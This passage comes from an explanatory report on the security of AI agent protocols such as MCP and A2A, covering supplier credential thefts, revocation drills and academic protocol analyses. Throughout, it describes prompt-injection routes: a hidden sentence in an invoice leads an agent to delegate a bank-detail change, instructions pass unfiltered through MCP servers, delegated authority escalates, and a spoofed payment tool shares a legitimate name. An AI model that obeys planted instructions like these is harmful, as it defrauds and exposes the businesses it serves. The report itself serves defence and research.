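Microsoft's summary also mentions a peak of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* attributes that peak to a separate round of password guessing, in which Microsoft saw no successful sign-ins. The attackers succeeded instead by using access that customers had already approved.

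The stolen credential worked only in tenants that had approved the application. According to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*, another wave of attempts against 16 tenants failed because most of them didn't use ConnectWise and had no such application to sign in to. Removing an unused application therefore protects a tenant if a credential is later stolen from the application's supplier.

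#### What ConnectWise could switch off

ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) dates the company's discovery of the problem to 14 October. Huntress saw the main sweep begin at 06:13 UTC on 15 October. ConnectWise disabled seven application identities at 07:00 UTC on 17 October, almost 49 hours after the sweep began, and revoked their credentials.

Disabling the applications stopped new sign-ins through them for every customer at once, which no individual customer could have done. But ConnectWise warned that access tokens already issued might keep working until they expired, and that disabling the applications didn't reverse any changes inside customers' tenants.

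For example, in one tenant, a ConnectWise application gave itself the global administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft 365, hours before the main sweep. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one belonging to a management tool and the other to Huntress's own security product. Both credentials were valid until 2028.

Shutting down ConnectWise's applications wouldn't have affected either credential, because both belonged to other applications. Replacing Huntress's legitimate credential wouldn't have removed the ones the attackers had added, since an application can have several credentials at once. Someone had to find and delete the added ones, and Huntress did.

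#### What only customers could check

ConnectWise could not determine which customers the attackers had affected because it had no access to the logs inside the customers' tenants. It asked its partners to check their own tenant and every customer tenant they managed for changes such as new credentials, administrator roles, users, permissions and mail-forwarding rules.

They also had to act quickly, because Microsoft's identity system normally keeps sign-in and audit records for only seven days on its free plan and 30 days on two paid plans. ConnectWise published detailed instructions at 01:00 UTC on 18 October. A customer on the free plan would have started losing its records of the 15 October sweep four days later, on 22 October, and upgrading wouldn't have restored them.

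Huntress saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles, mostly for managing email, in about 50 organisations. The activity looked like ConnectWise's own automation, but the company hadn't confirmed that when Help Net Security reported it. A customer that found such a role couldn't tell from the log entry alone whether it was normal.

Customers couldn't easily defend themselves with Microsoft's Conditional Access, which can restrict where and how accounts sign in. Its controls for application identities cover supported applications that a tenant has registered for its own use, but not a supplier's application that serves many tenants. A customer with rules for all its employees could still have none that applied to its backup software.

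ConnectWise restored the service with a new application that doesn't need a stored secret. Microsoft issues it short-lived tokens through a trust relationship that ConnectWise configured. This should prevent another theft of the same kind, but it doesn't narrow the backup service's permissions, and customers still depend on ConnectWise to protect the systems that can request tokens.

### Earlier cases at Salesloft and Commvault

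The ConnectWise attack had precedents. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) that attackers might have obtained application secrets from Commvault, another backup supplier, giving them access to its customers' Microsoft 365 environments. CISA thought this might be part of a wider campaign against cloud applications with default settings and high permissions.

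In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for business websites. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, where many customers kept their sales records. On 28 August, Google announced that the attackers had also obtained tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked the email tokens and disabled the integration.

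The first revocation was thorough for Salesforce but did not affect Google's tokens. No one could close this second route until investigators found it, and they announced it eight days after the first shutdown. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) lists Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler among the companies that confirmed an impact, and reports that Salesloft decided to take Drift offline while it reviewed the whole application. A current list of every service that Drift's tokens could reach would have made it easier to revoke all the tokens together.

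Fixing a vulnerability doesn't revoke credentials either. In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed a vulnerability in Azure API Management, a service that other companies use to control access to their software. The flaw might have exposed stored credentials. Microsoft fixed it on 19 November, but ConnectWise pointed out that the fix wouldn't cancel credentials someone had already copied. ConnectWise found no evidence of misuse but replaced its customers' keys as a precaution, so each customer using those keys had to update its own software.

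### What fast revocation costs

When ConnectWise disabled its applications, it also stopped its customers' backups. Customers couldn't restore older copies during the shutdown, even though ConnectWise had no sign that anyone had tampered with those copies. Backups and restores began to return on 28 October, 11 days after the shutdown started, and the full service was back on 19 November.

To restart backups, an administrator had to approve the new application in every tenant and then confirm that a backup had succeeded. An IT firm with 100 customers had to do this 100 times. ConnectWise had also suspended a security-monitoring service because it was connected to Cloud Backup, so some customers lost alerts when they needed to look for intruders.

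Despite these drawbacks, ConnectWise had good reason to act. Its credential worked for every customer that had approved the application, so leaving it active would have put them all at risk. ConnectWise reported no successful attacks in the environments it monitored after its measures began on 17 October, but it couldn't see into customers' tenants, where attackers might still have access they had set up earlier.

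Automatic revocation could have acted much sooner. Microsoft's security software has an alert for an application that makes itself a global administrator. A rule that immediately suspended the application might have stopped the attackers from adding the credentials that lasted until 2028, but it would have had less than about five minutes to act. A broader rule, covering any application that gave itself an administrator role, might also have cut off ConnectWise's software in the 50 or so organisations where the changes seemed legitimate.

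A company can estimate when suspension is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that a quick suspension would prevent, and *C* the cost of the interruption. Suspension makes sense when:

*pL* > *C*

If stopping all invoice work would cost €20,000 and could prevent a €400,000 loss, the company should act once it thinks the alert has more than a 5% chance of being real. If blocking only changes to bank details would cost €2,000 and could prevent the same loss, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. Narrower controls therefore let a company act on weaker evidence. In practice these amounts are guesses, but the comparison can help a company decide in advance which actions software may stop without a person's approval.

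Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*, an analysis of the ConnectWise case, also warns that aggressive automation can do damage. It recommends a plan for working without the supplier and an agreed way for people to make the decision. It adds that a second supplier is a poor fallback if it relies on the same compromised credentials.

According to the same analysis, the FBI warned on 13 November that some ARTEX campaigns went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. That is about as long as the 178 minutes that three unmonitored tokens can last. A company that starts looking for its suppliers' emergency contacts after an alert may be too late.

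### A revocation drill

Eurasia Review proposes that governments and large buyers ask for three tests of any trusted application. The customer should establish what the application can reach, measure which access survives a shutdown, and show that the service can return safely. For the invoice chain, the company could run the tests with its suppliers' agreement on a copy of the ledger that contains no real payments:

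1. **List the access.** Record every application, agent and key that can reach the ledger, what each may do, who at the company is responsible for it, and who can suspend it at night. Include old integrations that nobody uses.
2. **Start a long task.** Have B's agent work through test invoices while A receives updates over an open stream. Let the suppliers exchange their tokens as usual.
3. **Add a hidden credential.** One member of the security team adds a second, harmless credential without telling the people who will investigate.
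4. **Revoke the access.** Note the time, then disconnect the supplier in the way the company would during an attack. Keep the logs and disable applications instead of deleting them, since investigators may need their settings.
5. **Try to get back in.** Every minute, test the old access tokens, the refresh tokens, the tokens derived from them and the open stream. Check D's logs as well, because a supplier's statement that it has replaced a certificate doesn't prove that access has ended.
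6. **Search for what remains.** Ask the investigators to find the hidden credential and any new roles or permissions. Record how long it takes and which questions they need a supplier to answer.
7. **Restore the service.** Grant only the permissions the task needs, correct one test invoice successfully, and count the work that the company missed in the meantime.

The most useful result is the time of the last successful access at each company. Suppose the company expects all access to stop within 60 minutes, but C can still read the test ledger after 90. C may have a derived token that outlived the original, or a refresh token that nobody revoked. The company can then ask C to fix that fault and repeat the test. If C refuses to take part, the company must plan to disconnect C at D, where it has a contract and an administrator who can cut off C's access.

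## Weaknesses that recur across protocols or arise where they meet

Suppose every vendor in the invoice chain tests its own software and finds nothing wrong. A fraudster then hides a sentence in an invoice to get the supplier's bank details changed. Vendor C's MCP server gives B's agent an exact copy of the invoice. B's agent reads the hidden sentence, concludes that the supplier's records need updating, and uses A2A to pass the job to vendor E's agent, which maintains those records for the company. E's agent checks B's credentials, accepts the task and changes the bank details.

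### Correct parts, unsafe whole

This is a composition failure, in which each part meets its own rules but the whole is unsafe. C returned the right document, and E served a customer with valid credentials. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the protocols they studied assigns anyone to control what passes from one protocol to another, which makes it harder to blame B's agent, though it is the most obvious candidate.

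A composition failure appears only when the parts work together, so it is harder to locate than a bug in one component. If C's server let B read another customer's invoices, C's developers could reproduce the bug without involving B or E, and then fix it.

Weaknesses can arise between agents even when they all use the same protocol. The 11 flaws that Lotfi and colleagues confirmed in A2A include a circular delegation deadlock, where agents in a loop wait for one another. A2A sets no time limit on interrupted tasks, so the agents could wait indefinitely even if none of them breaks a rule.

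Whether a flaw is a bug or a composition failure depends on how complete the rules are, since software can easily follow rules that omit an important safeguard. People may also disagree about whether something is a fault at all. Zheng and colleagues mention a dispute over how MCP connects to programs on the user's own machine. The developers of the original software said the reported behaviour was intended, but systems built on it still needed protection once practical attacks appeared.

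### How AgentThread searches for failures

Zheng and colleagues' tool, AgentThread, checks five protocols for both kinds of weakness. The protocols are MCP; A2A; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents cryptographic identities; the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which its developers have archived; and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects other software to coding agents.

The analysis has five steps:

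1. The researchers collect each protocol's specification, data formats, examples and code. Where these disagree, the specification takes precedence.
2. With human help, software extracts the rules. It records whether each rule is required, recommended or optional, whom it applies to and where it appears. The software rejects a record if the source passage doesn't exist.
3. The software turns the rules into a model of the states the system can be in and the actions that move it between them. The actions include chance events, such as a token expiring, and moves by an attacker. If a rule has two possible readings, the model allows both.
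4. A program called a model checker tries the permitted sequences of actions, up to a limit of 12 operations, and returns the shortest one that breaks a safety condition.
5. Where possible, the researchers replay that sequence on real software. Hand-written adapters turn each action into a call to the software, and AgentThread checks the same safety condition after each call.

One of the failures it found in MCP takes only two actions. In simplified form, the model goes through these states:

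| Action | Session | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | None |
| The client opens a session | Open | Valid |
| The client closes the session | Closed | Valid |

The safety condition requires that closing a session also end the credential that came with it. The version of MCP studied recommended limits on token lifetimes but didn't specify revocation, so the search reached the last row without any attacker.

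This may not be a fault, since developers often let a token outlast a connection so that the user doesn't have to approve access again. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so the sequence can't happen there in this form, but a credential can still outlast the task that needed it.

A model checker shows what the rules permit, but not how often it happens. A pass doesn't rule out failures that take more than 12 operations or depend on something the formal model leaves out, such as the language model's reasoning.

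### What the five protocols have in common

AgentThread applies 11 checks to each protocol, which makes 55 combinations. In the table, "confirmed" means the failure appeared both in the model and in software tests, while "model" means it appeared only in the analysis of the specification.

| Check | MCP | A2A | ANP | ACP | Agent Client Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | Model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
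| Session lifecycle | Model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Model |
| Identity binding | Model | Pass | Pass | Model | N/A |
| Proof of capabilities | Confirmed | Pass | N/A | Model | N/A |
| Credentials and registries | Confirmed | Confirmed | Model | Confirmed | Model |
| No widening of delegated authority | N/A | Confirmed | N/A | Model | N/A |
| Content integrity | Confirmed | N/A | N/A | Model | Model |
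| Explicit consent | Confirmed | Confirmed | Model | Confirmed | Model |
| Complete audit records | Confirmed | Confirmed | Model | Confirmed | Model |
| Fail-secure defaults | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Safe composition | Model | Model | Model | N/A | N/A |

The totals are 35 findings, 10 passes and 10 combinations where the check doesn't apply or the researchers didn't run it. Of the findings, 12 are confirmed and 23 come from the specification analysis alone.

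Zheng and colleagues name two gaps common to all five protocols, in audit records and in credential handling. In their table, all five also fail on explicit consent and on fail-secure defaults, which refuse a request when a necessary check is missing or doesn't work. These four shared gaps matter more to a deployer than the total, because switching from one of these protocols to another wouldn't close them.

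Strong identity checks don't close these gaps either. ANP has the strongest built-in protections of the five protocols, including encryption between agents, but it still fails on consent, audit records and revocation.

#### Missing rules and broken rules

Most of the findings describe requirements that a protocol lacks, not violations of its rules. For example, A2A fails the delegation check because it has no rule limiting what an agent may pass on, which Zheng and colleagues class as a gap in the design. In their counterexample, one agent delegates a permission to a second, and an attacker then passes it on with more authority than the second agent received.

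The clearest breach is in MCP, whose specification requires servers to sanitise tool output. In tests, five planted instructions passed through MCP's development kit unchanged. This alone shows little about finished products, because developers could add a filter to servers they build with the kit. But three official example servers also let through every planted instruction in the tests, whether it came from a web page, a database or a code repository.

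It is less clear what a compliant server should do. The server can remove harmful code, but a planted instruction may be an ordinary sentence. "Please use our new bank account" could be fraud or a genuine notice from a supplier. A server that deleted every such sentence would make invoices less useful.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the most severe finding in any single protocol is that the Agent Client Protocol does not limit where a coding agent can write files. It also makes asking permission optional, so text in an untrusted code repository could lead the agent to change security settings outside the project.

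#### How firm the counts are

Some of the 80 software tests run the software until it does something unsafe. Others only inspect the code to confirm that it lacks a function or field for a particular safeguard, which shows that the safeguard is missing but not that an attack works.

| Software tested | Tests |
|---|---|
| MCP development kit | 18 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 16 |
| A2A development kit | 13 |
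| ACP | 9 |
| Combinations of protocols | 9 |
| ANP | 8 |
| MCP example servers | 7 |

The counts also don't quite agree. The summary of the tests lists several failures in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol as confirmed, but the main table shows them only at the specification level. Going by the summary, at least 19 of the 35 findings would be confirmed. The models of single protocols broke 24 of their 35 safety conditions, which is fewer than the number of findings. Some conditions may count towards more than one finding, or some findings may rest on missing text alone.

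Of the 45 checks that applied, 35 (78%) failed. This figure doesn't estimate how many working systems are unsafe, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating their results that way. They chose the protocols and the checks, and a deployer may have added a safeguard that the protocol lacks. In one test, MCP's web connection made up for a weakness in how the protocol handled sessions.

### When two protocols meet

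Zheng and colleagues study combinations by joining two models with a bridge, the software that carries content or authority from one side to the other. They give each bridge a contract, a fixed list of what it may read, change or use. The model checker then searches for sequences that break a safety obligation anywhere along the route.

| Combination | Obligations | Failures | Any tests on software? |
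|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | No |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | No |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | No |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | No |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | No |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | No |
| Total | 43 | 30 | |

The failure rate, 30 out of 43, depends on which obligations the researchers included. Thirty-one of them concern possible attack routes. The other 12 are controls, for example that a bridge doesn't create its own login or hide a delegation record. If all 12 controls held, 30 of the 31 attack routes were open.

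The failures follow three patterns. In the first, an intermediary hides what happens beyond it. For example, an MCP server may call another MCP server, and the original client can't observe the second call.

In the second pattern, the two protocols have different rules for consent or authority, and the bridge reconciles them without notifying anyone. For example, one protocol may require the user to approve each action, while the other requires approval only once per session. If the bridge treats approval of one action as approval for the whole session, it gives the agent more authority than the user intended.

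In the third pattern, ANP can verify who sent a message but not whether its contents are safe. A trusted agent can pass on a planted instruction by mistake, and the instruction then arrives intact in an encrypted message.

#### A failure that neither audit covers

A problem similar to the changed bank details arises when MCP and A2A are used together. An agent receives a tool's output through MCP and coordinates other agents through A2A. In the model, an instruction planted in that output leads the coordinating agent to give another agent more authority than it originally had.

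No complete record of this exists, because the bridge lies outside the audit scope of both protocols. C's log would show that B read an invoice, and E's log would show that B asked for a change of bank details. Both entries would be correct, but neither would show that the invoice caused the request. A shared trace identifier could link the two entries, but B would still have to record what its agent read before acting.

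The case is only partly a composition failure, because it starts with an MCP server breaking its own protocol's rule to sanitise tool output. A compliant server would make the attack harder but couldn't recognise every false statement in an invoice, so the route from one protocol to the other would still need a control.

The evidence for this case is also limited to a model, because Zheng and colleagues had no production bridge between MCP and A2A to test. They tested only two combinations on software, and for one of those, only one of five tests ran the attack while the other four inspected code. They modelled only two protocols at a time to keep the search manageable, so their results don't cover failures that require three.

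### Why A2A passes checks where A2ABreak found flaws

A2A passes AgentThread's checks on identity and capabilities, but Lotfi and colleagues found flaws in both areas using A2ABreak. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different properties.

| | AgentThread | A2ABreak |
|---|---|---|
| A2A version | Development kit 0.3.25 | Specification 1.0.0 |
| Tests on software | Yes | No |
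| Treatment of optional safeguards | Can count as gaps | Assumed to be on |
| Identity | Passes a check on identity binding | Each agent can identify only its immediate caller |
| Capabilities | Passes a check on proof of capabilities | A signed card doesn't show that the listed skills are real |
| Delegation | Authority can grow | Authority can grow |

Zheng and colleagues don't state the conditions for the two checks that A2A passes. A2A lets an agent authenticate the party calling it, which may be enough to pass a check on identity binding. Lotfi and colleagues ask whether the last agent can verify the person who made the original request, and a protocol can fail that test even if it lets each agent authenticate its caller.

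The capability check may differ in the same way. MCP fails it because its specification doesn't cover proof of capabilities. A2A lets an operator sign an Agent Card, but Lotfi and colleagues' standard would require a third party to vouch for each skill.

The difference in versions is a weaker explanation, because the flaws are in the newer version and A2A would have had to drop a protection that the older one had. The difference still limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the software tests, since a result from kit 0.3.25 may not hold for a kit built to version 1.0.

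The studies agree more than their labels suggest. AgentThread finds that delegated authority can grow in A2A, and that joining two groups of A2A agents can make this worse. Deployers therefore shouldn't treat the passes as evidence that A2A protects identity across a whole chain.

### Two broader comparisons

Two other studies compare protocols more broadly but rely more on the researchers' judgement. Anbiaee and colleagues assessed 12 risks in each of MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol that lets agents negotiate how they will communicate. The risks cover setup, operation and updates.

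Each risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. For example, a likely event with a moderate impact scores 3 × 2 = 6 and counts as high risk.

None of the four protocols had low risk at every stage. MCP and Agora had the highest risk overall, A2A ranked in the middle during setup and operation, and ANP had the lowest risk during setup because of its cryptographic identities. All four had medium to high risk during updates, when old permissions can remain in effect and an agent can revert to a version with known flaws.

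These ratings come from studying designs, not from incidents. Some also depend on how companies use a protocol. For example, one reason for MCP's high rating is that its tokens rarely expire, but the authorisation server usually sets how long a token lasts.

#### Choosing between two tools with the same name

Anbiaee and colleagues also ran an experiment on MCP. They connected a client to two servers that offered a payment tool under the same name, one from an approved payment company and one from an attacker. The attacker's tool returned a believable approval. They ran 100 trials under each of seven conditions:

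| How the client chose | Condition | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|
| First in a fixed list | Approved server first | 0% |
| First in a fixed list | Attacker first | 100% |
| First in a registry | File names favour the approved server | 0% |
| First in a registry | File names favour the attacker | 100% |
| Best match to the task | Approved tool has the more convincing description | 0% |
| Best match to the task | Attacker's tool has the more convincing description | 100% |
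| Best match to the task, random choice in a tie | Identical descriptions | 52% |

The experiment shows that a client can send a payment request to an attacker without any stolen password or broken encryption, because a tool's name isn't tied to its provider. It doesn't show how often real agents make this mistake. In the first six conditions, a fixed rule gives the same answer in all 100 trials, and the 52% is about what a coin toss would produce.

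Anbiaee and colleagues expect further problems when companies combine protocols that handle trust differently. An attacker might push a connection towards the weaker protocol's protections (a downgrade), or relay a valid message to a context where it means something else. They recommend that any bridge between protocols carry identity, capabilities and origin in a common form, tied to the protocol they came from. They didn't test these attacks or the recommended fix.

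#### Scores for three protocols

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared A2A, ACP and CORAL. In CORAL, agents communicate through a central server and can pay each other through a blockchain. The paper checked each protocol for 14 types of vulnerability, giving one point for each one confirmed and half a point for each one the protocol only partly prevented, so a higher score means more exposure. A2A scored 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7.

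The ranking isn't a fair comparison because the evidence differs for each protocol. The researchers judged A2A from published literature alone. For ACP, they attacked a simulation they had built, with signature checks deliberately left incomplete to imitate a careless deployment. CORAL is the only protocol whose own public server software they attacked.

CORAL's score also doesn't match the detailed results. The summary counts five confirmed vulnerabilities and four partial ones, while the detailed table lists four confirmed and seven that the researchers considered possible but didn't test. The individual test results, especially those from CORAL's server, are more informative than the totals.

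### Sending everything through one gateway

A deployer could respond to composition failures by sending all its agents' traffic through one gateway, a program that checks each request before forwarding it. The bridge between protocols would then have an owner. None of these studies tested such a gateway, so its benefits are largely inferred from how the failures happen.

A gateway could require a valid token for every call, even to a server whose developer left out authorisation. It could block tools that a task doesn't need and add a trace identifier to each request. It could also attach the provider's name to every tool, which would prevent the mix-up in Anbiaee and colleagues' experiment if the gateway had a trusted list of providers.

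A gateway's main advantage over a single server is that it can follow a sequence of calls. In the Snyk Labs case, where a planted instruction led an agent to read a private file and send it out, a gateway could have recorded the web page, the file and the outgoing message. The contracts in AgentThread's models suggest a rule that a task may read private files or send data out, but not both.

But a gateway can't determine why an agent made a call. A rule against sending anything after reading outside text would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop an agent from answering a supplier's question about an invoice. The deployer could ask a person to approve such cases, though this would mean more interruptions.

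#### What the gateway can't see

The gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. In the invoice chain, it could check the employee's request to A and A's answer. B's calls to C and B's task for E pass between other companies, so the change of bank details would bypass the gateway.

The company could ask its vendors to send those calls through its gateway too. B might agree for a large customer, but if it had 50 customers, each with its own gateway, it would have to connect its agent to all 50. B would also have to show the company who its suppliers are and what its calls contain, which A2A's design lets B keep private.

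Even then, the gateway would see only the inputs and outputs of B's agent, not how the agent reached its decision. B could also copy the company's data to another system without making a call through the gateway. If agents encrypt messages to each other, as ANP allows, the gateway can't read the contents without the keys.

#### What depends on the gateway

A central checkpoint's protections and faults affect everyone behind it. CORAL's server is the closest example in these studies. In 50 trials, it rejected every altered or repeated message and kept each session's data separate. But in all 50, it accepted a client that had a valid session number and an invalid secret key, and it accepted agents with made-up names. An attacker who got in this way could read the session's traffic.

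Louck and colleagues also opened 20 sessions at once without hitting a limit, which suggests that an attacker could overload the server. A2A avoids this risk because its agents can connect directly, without a central registry.

An ordinary fault could be just as disruptive. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours), and every agent that relies on it stops during those hours. The deployer could let traffic bypass a broken gateway, but that would give an attacker a reason to break it.

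A gateway that stores credentials for many services is also a valuable target. The 2026 flaw in Azure API Management, which companies use for a similar purpose, might have exposed the credentials stored there.

A gateway still makes sense for agents and tools that a company runs itself, if the services behind it keep their own checks. For example, E could require a named employee of the company to approve any change to bank details, whichever route the request took. The planted sentence in the invoice would then have triggered an approval request, and the employee could have phoned the supplier before anyone sent money.

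## Who is responsible for each safeguard

Vendor E could have prevented the change of bank details by asking a named employee to approve it, but perhaps nobody had told E to do so. B may have assumed that E checked such changes, A may have assumed that B did, and the company may have assumed that A had sold it a safe product.

"Responsible" can mean four things here, and each can apply to a different party. Suppose the company stops using C, so someone should cut off C's access to the ledger at D. C may have a duty to do this, if its contract requires it to give up access it no longer needs. The company's administrator and D have the practical ability, because either can disconnect C, whether or not a contract requires it. If nobody acts and money goes missing, the company's finance director is accountable, meaning she has to explain the failure and put it right, although she may never have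 heard of C. Legal liability, the obligation to pay for the loss, could fall on A, because the company's contract is with A.

A safeguard is likely to fail when the company responsible for it needs another company to carry it out. ConnectWise, for example, could disable its own applications but had to rely on customers to find the access that attackers had left behind.

### The shared-responsibility model of cloud computing

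Cloud providers and their customers divide security under the shared-responsibility model. Amazon Web Services describes its part as security "of" the cloud and the customer's part as security "in" the cloud. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software that separates one customer from another. The customer decides who may sign in, what they may do and which data to store.

How responsibility is divided between provider and customer depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, while a customer that buys a finished accounting application leaves this to the provider. In both cases, the customer can find out what it is responsible for before it uses the service.

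The invoice chain fits this model as long as every connection is fixed. D secures its ledger software, and the company decides whether C may connect to it. The company is responsible if the administrator approves too many permissions, and D is responsible if it ignores the limits in C's token.

The model works less well once an agent chooses its own tools and suppliers while it runs. B's agent might find E through an Agent Card during a task. The company then depends on E without seeing E's terms, and no document divides the work between them.

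The line between data and software also becomes unclear. A cloud customer is responsible for its data, and the provider for the software that processes it. The fraudster's hidden sentence was part of the company's data, but it caused harm because B's agent treated it as an instruction. The company could say that B's software was faulty, and B could say that the company supplied a dangerous invoice.

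Responsibility for settings is similarly hard to assign. If a cloud customer makes a private folder public, the settings record that choice. But an agent processing an invoice may switch to a more powerful tool because the first one failed. The company set the task, vendor B built the agent and another vendor trained the model, but none of them chose that tool.

A deployer can recover much of the cloud model by restricting the agent to approved suppliers and tools. Reid and colleagues consider locking down the operating scope as one of two settings for agents in open environments. The deployer would have to settle the division of work in advance, and this task grows quickly if suppliers may call one another, since ten suppliers make 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). A short list is easier to manage, but it prevents the agent from using a better supplier it finds during a task.

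### A division for the invoice chain

The table gives one possible division of the work, based on what each party can do. Much of it goes beyond what the protocols require or the vendors have promised. "Agent vendor" covers both A and B.

| Party | Identity | Tool limits | Logging | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol author | Define how to pass on the requester and the chain | Define how a tool states the scopes it needs | Require a shared trace identifier | Define how a withdrawal reaches later hops |
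| Software-kit maintainer | Check tokens by default | Refuse calls that lack the right scope | Copy trace identifiers automatically | Recheck permission while a stream is open |
| Model vendor | Identify the agent vendor using the model | Train the model to prefer less powerful tools | Record which model version answered | Block an agent vendor's access to the model |
| Agent vendor | Give each agent its own identity and pass on the employee's | Hide tools that the task doesn't need | Record what the agent read before it acted | Stop tasks and cancel its own tokens |
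| Tool-server operator (C) | Check who is calling and for whom | Check permission for each tool | Record each call and the permission behind it | Refuse B and give up its tokens for D |
| Deployer | Keep a list of agents and close old staff accounts | Approve only the permissions a task needs | Obtain a right to the vendors' records | Disconnect C at D |
| Data-service owner (D) | Tell the employee apart from C | Refuse changes outside the task | Record every change to the ledger | Cancel C's tokens |

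Every column requires action from several parties. D can't check the employee's permissions unless A, B and C pass on the employee's identity, and they have no common way to do this until the protocol authors define one. But D can require approval for risky changes without waiting for the others, and E could have done the same.

The model vendor has the fewest responsibilities in the table because it can't see the company's accounts or permissions. It can make the agent less likely to obey a planted instruction, but another party has to limit the damage when the agent obeys one.

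Vendors also decide which risks they leave to others. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server that connects agents to Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys. It warns that a server's tools can change after a user approves them, and that a malicious server can override a trusted server's tools. The document excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model, which is reasonable because HashiCorp doesn't choose the model, but a deployer still needs to know who covers that risk. If the model's vendor also excludes damage done through outside tools, neither vendor has accepted responsibility for damage done when a misled model uses a working tool.

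### Duties that the software doesn't enforce

In the study behind AgentThread, Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is responsible for each safeguard. Their 35 responsibility records are separate from the tool's 35 security findings. The records cover MCP (14 records), A2A (9), the Agent Client Protocol (7) and ANP (5), but not the archived ACP.

Each record links a rule in the specification to the party that has to follow it and shows whether the protocol's development kit enforces the rule. One published example is the rule that content an agent has read must not authorise the agent to open local files or send data out. The MCP specification doesn't contain this rule, and the kit doesn't enforce it. The record labels it an orphan, meaning a safeguard that no party is responsible for.

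The records contain 32 gaps. In 18 of them (56%), the specification assigns a duty but the kit provides no way to enforce it, so a company that builds on the kit has to notice the duty and write the safeguard itself. The rest include duties without an owner, duties split between several parties, and orphans.

ANP's check of cryptographic identities was the only security safeguard that both had an owner and was enforced by the software. The other rules the software enforced covered message formats and how sessions open and close.

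These figures describe development kits, and a finished product can do more. For example, a kit can't design the screen on which an employee approves a payment, so some of the 18 duties may belong in the product. The records also depend on which safeguards the researchers looked for and on the MCP specification they used, from November 2025. The records are better evidence that duties and software often don't match than of how often the mismatch leaves a working system unprotected.

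#### Who looks after the bridge

According to Zheng and colleagues, no protocol is responsible for securing the connection between components in any of three arrangements: MCP servers that call other MCP servers, agents that coordinate others through A2A, and coding agents that use MCP tools. In the Snyk Labs case, for example, each server was responsible for its own function, and the program that ran the agent was responsible for choosing tools, but no part was responsible for what passed between them.

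Failures between protocols are also hard to report. A researcher who finds a fault in one protocol can contact the specification's authors, the kit's maintainers or the developer of a product. When the fault lies between protocols, each of them can reply that their own part works as intended. Security teams usually ask for a reproducible attack, evidence of harm and a clear fix, but the fix may need changes from companies that don't work together.

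When someone reports a flaw in one official MCP kit, its maintainers check whether the other kits share it and try to release the fixes together, according to the Model Context Protocol project. The project's Security Interest Group passes wider threats to whichever group owns the subject, and its scope includes verifying a server's identity, according to the Model Context Protocol site. Both arrangements are for MCP, and a failure that requires both MCP and A2A is only partly the MCP project's responsibility. Both protocols now come under the Linux Foundation, which would be a natural place to settle who should fix such a failure.

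### The dispute over MCP's local launch

Companies can also disagree about who is responsible for a safeguard within one protocol. An MCP client can run a command from its configuration to start a server program on the same machine, then exchange messages with the server through standard input and output (STDIO).

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a critical flaw. If an application lets an outsider influence the configuration, the outsider can choose what the machine runs. OX blamed the official development kits, because every developer who uses one inherits the behaviour. It reported running commands on six live platforms and making more than 30 private disclosures to affected projects.

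OX also reported more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The downloads measure how widely people use the kits, but many of the resulting applications may give outsiders no access to the configuration. The six platforms are stronger evidence because OX tested them. OX sells security software and announced new product features alongside the research, so it benefits from the attention.

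#### What Anthropic replied

OX says it repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design and Anthropic declined. According to OX, Anthropic considers the launch method a secure default and leaves it to developers to check their input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes that description to OX and reports that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected". Anthropic had published no separate statement and didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

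The Model Context Protocol project's security policy gives a fuller argument for a similar position, though it is a general policy, not a response to OX. A local server can already run code on the user's machine because the user asked to run it, so the kit doesn't try to protect the client and the server from each other. A deployer that wants to give the server fewer privileges has to isolate it, and the policy warns that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox".

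The policy concerns possible attacks between a client and a server. OX's complaint is mainly about a third party who can choose which program the client starts, so the policy doesn't fully address it.

#### The case for each side

Anthropic's position is strongest if we treat the kit as a general programming tool. Most programming languages have a function that starts another program, and their designers don't consider the function flawed when a developer passes a stranger's text to it. The kit has no way to check which commands the user intends. A fixed list of permitted programs would block developers who run their own servers, and it might give a false sense of safety, since OX found a way around one product's list.

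OX bases its argument on how many developers made the same mistake, counting more than 200 open-source projects among those exposed. If each project had a 95% chance of checking its input properly, about ten in every 200 would still be unsafe. One change to the official kits could protect all the exposed projects once they updated, including those whose developers had never thought about the problem.

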